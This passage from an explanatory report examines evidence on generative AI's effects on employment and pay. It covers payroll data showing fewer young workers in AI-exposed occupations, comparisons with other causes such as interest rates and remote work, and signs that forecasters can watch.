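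However, a much simpler method would have predicted job growth just as well. Coelli and Borland sorted occupations by whether they were routine and whether they were manual, following the 2003 paper by Autor and colleagues. Once they accounted for these categories, Frey and Osborne's probabilities no longer helped to explain which occupations grew. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1 per cent, and the other groups by 11 to 12 per cent. The probabilities also missed some very large changes. Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides as high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

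Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, followed 70 of the occupations from 2019 to 2024. These are some of their results:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Change in employment, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −51% |
| Models | 98% | +131% |
| Roofers | 90% | +5% |
| Technical writers | 89% | +9% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | −33% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | −7% |
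| Interpreters and translators | 38% | −9% |
| Editors | 6% | −1% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | +4% |

On average, employment fell by 3 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 6 per cent in those at moderate risk, and rose by 8 per cent in those at low risk. These averages count every occupation equally, regardless of size. If people who work as models were excluded, the average fall in the high-risk group would also be about 6 per cent. The 70 occupations aren't typical, because Broady and colleagues started from a list of occupations for which Microsoft's Copilot was most and least useful.

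Even large falls in employment may have little to do with new technology, since an occupation can shrink for decades for long-standing reasons. An article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics took occupations that writers on automation had cited as examples and compared their growth after 2008 with their growth in the decade before. It found little sign that job losses had accelerated. The article predates generative AI, but it is just as necessary now to compare job losses with the earlier trend.

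### Young workers in the payroll records

The most detailed evidence on generative AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies with over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) combined ADP's records with the 2023 exposure labels. In November 2025 it reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers had seen no such decline. The number of software developers in this age group had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its late-2022 peak.

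The August 2026 version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a fixed set of companies until June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 = 0.81). About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs.

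Measured the new way, the gap widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later. The 16 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with these because it came from a comparison within companies, which rules out the possibility that exposed workers happened to be at companies that were doing badly. The new measure doesn't adjust for this. The comparison within companies still shows a gap in the same direction, but its results now depend more on which companies are included and how the data are handled.

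There is no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment at these companies rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4 per cent. Employment can grow overall despite the gap for young workers because people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workforce. If they were a tenth of the workforce and lost a fifth of their jobs, total employment would fall by only 2 per cent.

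Companies mostly reduced the number of young workers by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing more, so the widening gap doesn't necessarily mean that the effect of AI is growing. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people aged 22 each year and they all stay until they turn 26, so it employs 400 people in this age group. If it cuts hiring to 80 a year, the number falls to 380 after one year, 360 after two and 320 after four. The gap grows from 5 to 20 per cent, although hiring fell only once. Real numbers adjust faster because people change jobs.

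The size of the gap is also uncertain for the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the payroll records. The survey showed a gap of only 2 points, which could be due to chance. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differed mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The payroll results are therefore a good guide to white-collar industries, but they are a poor basis for estimating the national shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs.

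### Other surveys and other countries

Anthropic compared the quarter of American workers who had the highest observed exposure with the 30 per cent who had none. It found no clear difference in how the two groups' unemployment had changed since ChatGPT's release. The survey it used could detect a difference of about one percentage point. A quarter of American workers is roughly 40 million people, so an extra 400,000 unemployed might have been barely detectable.

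Unemployment figures also tend to miss the people most likely to be affected. A graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and one who goes back to university isn't unemployed. Anthropic therefore also measured how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. They entered highly exposed occupations at a rate 14 per cent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, with no such fall for older workers. This result only just reached statistical significance, but it agrees with the payroll records even though Anthropic used different data and a different measure of exposure.

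The pattern in France is similar. The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. The evidence is weaker in Canada. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

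The Canadian result shows why a comparison group matters. If youth hiring falls by 15 per cent in jobs exposed to AI and by 12 per cent in other jobs, AI can explain at most a small part of the fall in exposed jobs.

### Separating AI from other causes

Several other things happened around the time of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. American interest rates had been rising since March. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. More people worked from home, which may make beginners harder to train, and students had missed months of normal teaching.

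To separate these causes, researchers look for places where they would have different effects.

| Possible cause | What we would expect if it explained the gap | What the payroll records show |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | No gap between occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates | Almost the same gap |
| Cuts at technology companies | No gap without those companies and computer occupations | A similar gap |
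| Remote work | No gap among jobs that people can't do from home | A gap there too |
| Problems in graduates' education | A much smaller gap between occupations with similar shares of graduates | About half the gap |

In the comparison behind the last row, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations starts at 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 points after accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 after also accounting for interest rates and remote work. The 8-point gap could be due to chance in these data.

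Which figure is closer to AI's effect depends on why graduate jobs did badly. If the cause was disrupted schooling, researchers should remove its effect, and the smaller figure is better. But AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. If that is why graduate jobs did badly, accounting for education removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. The payroll records don't show which explanation is right, so the two figures are best treated as a range.

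The role of remote work is also less settled than the table suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, found a much weaker link between AI exposure and employment after accounting for remote work. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data, exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young.

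Among experienced workers, employment in the exposed occupations didn't fall behind employment in the others. That counts against explanations that would affect everybody in an occupation, such as falling demand for its services. It is weaker evidence against a general hiring slowdown, which mainly hurts people who don't have a job yet. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, whereas many people in less exposed jobs start at 18. A slowdown could therefore reduce the number of 22- to 25-year-olds more in exposed jobs, even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, which is fairly good evidence against this explanation.

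Employment of young people in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones during the pandemic, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise by about November 2022, which was too early for AI to have caused it. Counting the whole fall as an effect of AI would nearly double the estimated effect.

The remaining 17 points came after ChatGPT's release. If companies had only been correcting their pandemic hiring, the fall should have stopped once employment returned to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. That argument is weaker because a single lasting cut in hiring can widen the gap for several years. The hiring rate would be better evidence. If hiring in exposed occupations recovers as interest rates fall, AI probably wasn't the main cause.

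Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't can mislead. A company that is growing quickly may have more money for both AI and new staff, which would make AI look good for jobs, while one in trouble may adopt AI because it already plans to cut costs. Hampole and colleagues therefore relied on companies' old recruiting ties with universities. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't identify the companies in their data, so they compared states. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states that use Claude most for their size. Those states may also differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

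A large employer could get a clearer answer by giving AI agents to a randomly chosen half of its offices a year before the others and comparing how many people each group hires. The comparison would still leave out jobs lost at competitors that couldn't keep up.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say they can't yet answer definitively whether AI is causing the gap. AI probably explains some of it, since the gap is widest where people use AI to automate work and several rival explanations fail. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

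### Evidence on pay

Pay has changed much less than hiring. In the payroll records, base pay after inflation followed similar paths in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, so they would not show cuts to these forms of pay, which make up a large part of earnings in some highly exposed jobs.

Average pay can also rise when nobody gets a raise. Suppose a company has ten juniors earning $50,000 and ten seniors earning $90,000, so the average is $70,000. If five juniors leave and the company doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $76,700. To avoid this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer. Their pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure.

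The investment company Apollo found that wages have grown more slowly in occupations that use AI heavily, which is consistent with the result for people who stayed. Broady and colleagues report a similar pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, average pay before adjusting for inflation rose by about 7 per cent in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and 21 per cent in those where it was least useful. But the second group has only 35 occupations and includes oral surgeons, whose pay rose by 52 per cent between 2019 and 2024, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference. Labour shortages in manual jobs would also make pay grow faster there, even if AI were not holding down pay elsewhere.

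The small changes in pay so far could have several explanations. Employers rarely cut the wages of existing staff, so any effect on pay may take time to appear. AI may also be taking over expert tasks in some occupations and simple ones in others, which would push pay in opposite directions and leave the average almost unchanged. To test the second explanation, researchers would have to group occupations by the kind of task AI takes over, because grouping them by exposure alone would hide the opposing effects.

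### How the six questions have held up

Exposure to AI helps predict which occupations now employ fewer young people, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of young people employed rose in about 30 per cent of the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with about 60 per cent of the least exposed fifth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of Claude use to measure how often people hand an occupation's tasks over to AI and how often they keep working on them with its help. They compared occupations on each measure, holding the other measure and total usage constant. An occupation with one standard deviation more automating use had about 10 per cent lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, or about 8 per cent lower with more recent usage records. More use that complements workers had no clear association with growth for young people,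 but was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth for people aged 41 to 49.

This is the best evidence so far that whether AI automates work or augments it matters for jobs. It isn't proof, because people may automate most in occupations where work was already standardised, which companies could have moved abroad or given to ordinary software anyway.

The evidence for the other questions is much thinner:

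| Question | Closest test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can an employer separate the tasks? | Hampole and colleagues' study of concentrated exposure, 2010 to 2023 | Supports the idea, but mostly for older kinds of AI |
| Does AI take the expert tasks? | Autor and Thompson's study of 303 occupations, 1980 to 2018 | Supports the idea for pay, less securely for employment |
| Will people buy more? | Unemployment in Richmond's groups, which combine demand with human requirements | No support, but a weak test |
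| Are buyers free to choose AI? | Falling orders for freelancers | Fits, but doesn't compare buyers of the same work |
| How will members respond? | Individual cases, such as Hollywood's contracts | No test across occupations |

Growing demand may protect an occupation without protecting its beginners. Lower prices probably increase demand more for software than for customer service, yet in the payroll records the number of young workers fell in both occupations after 2022, while the number of older workers grew.

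Nobody seems to have tested whether adding data on demand, buyers or licences to an exposure score makes forecasts more accurate. The effect of licences would be fairly easy to test in the United States, where states have different rules for the same occupation. Researchers could compare employment of court reporters in states that require a human in the courtroom with employment in states that don't, before and after speech recognition improved. To test demand, they would need elasticities estimated from actual price changes rather than by a language model.

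A full test would cover perhaps 100 occupations. Assessors would answer all six questions for each one now and publish their forecasts, so that they couldn't fit their answers to the outcome.

The forecasts would also have to be more accurate than a simple extension of past trends. Anthropic notes that the government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have added little to what past trends would have predicted. The number of American customer service representatives fell by 11 per cent between 2022 and 2025. At the same rate, 83 of every 100 would remain after five more years, compared with the 74 forecast for the end of 2031. If the actual number is 80, extending the trend will have been more accurate than the forecast based on questions about tasks, buyers and demand.

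### Signs to watch

An assessor doesn't have to wait until 2031 to notice that a forecast is going wrong. If AI is reducing the need for an occupation, the effects are likely to appear in roughly this order:

1. **Commissions and vacancies.** These can fall almost at once, with small, simple orders going first. Vacancies are a less reliable sign than they used to be, because AI makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill. Orders that clients have paid for are better evidence.
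2. **Beginners' hiring.** The assessor should count new recruits rather than the number of young workers, which takes longer to change. The fall should be larger than in less exposed occupations and larger than for experienced recruits. If hiring has fallen equally everywhere, the economy is a more likely cause than AI.
3. **Pay.** Freelance rates can drop within months, but salaries usually take years to adjust. Starting salaries and bonuses should move before the base pay of existing staff. It is best to follow the same people over time, since the average can rise just because there are fewer beginners.
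4. **Total employment.** This is usually the last to change, since most companies can shrink without dismissals. One bad year proves little, so the assessor should look for a fall over two or three years that is faster than the occupation's earlier trend.

The order can differ when an employer can replace a whole department at once. A company that switches its call centre to AI may dismiss hundreds of experienced people in the same month that it stops hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence from California of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs. In occupations with a weak bundle and one large employer, the employer may therefore announce layoffs before pay changes.
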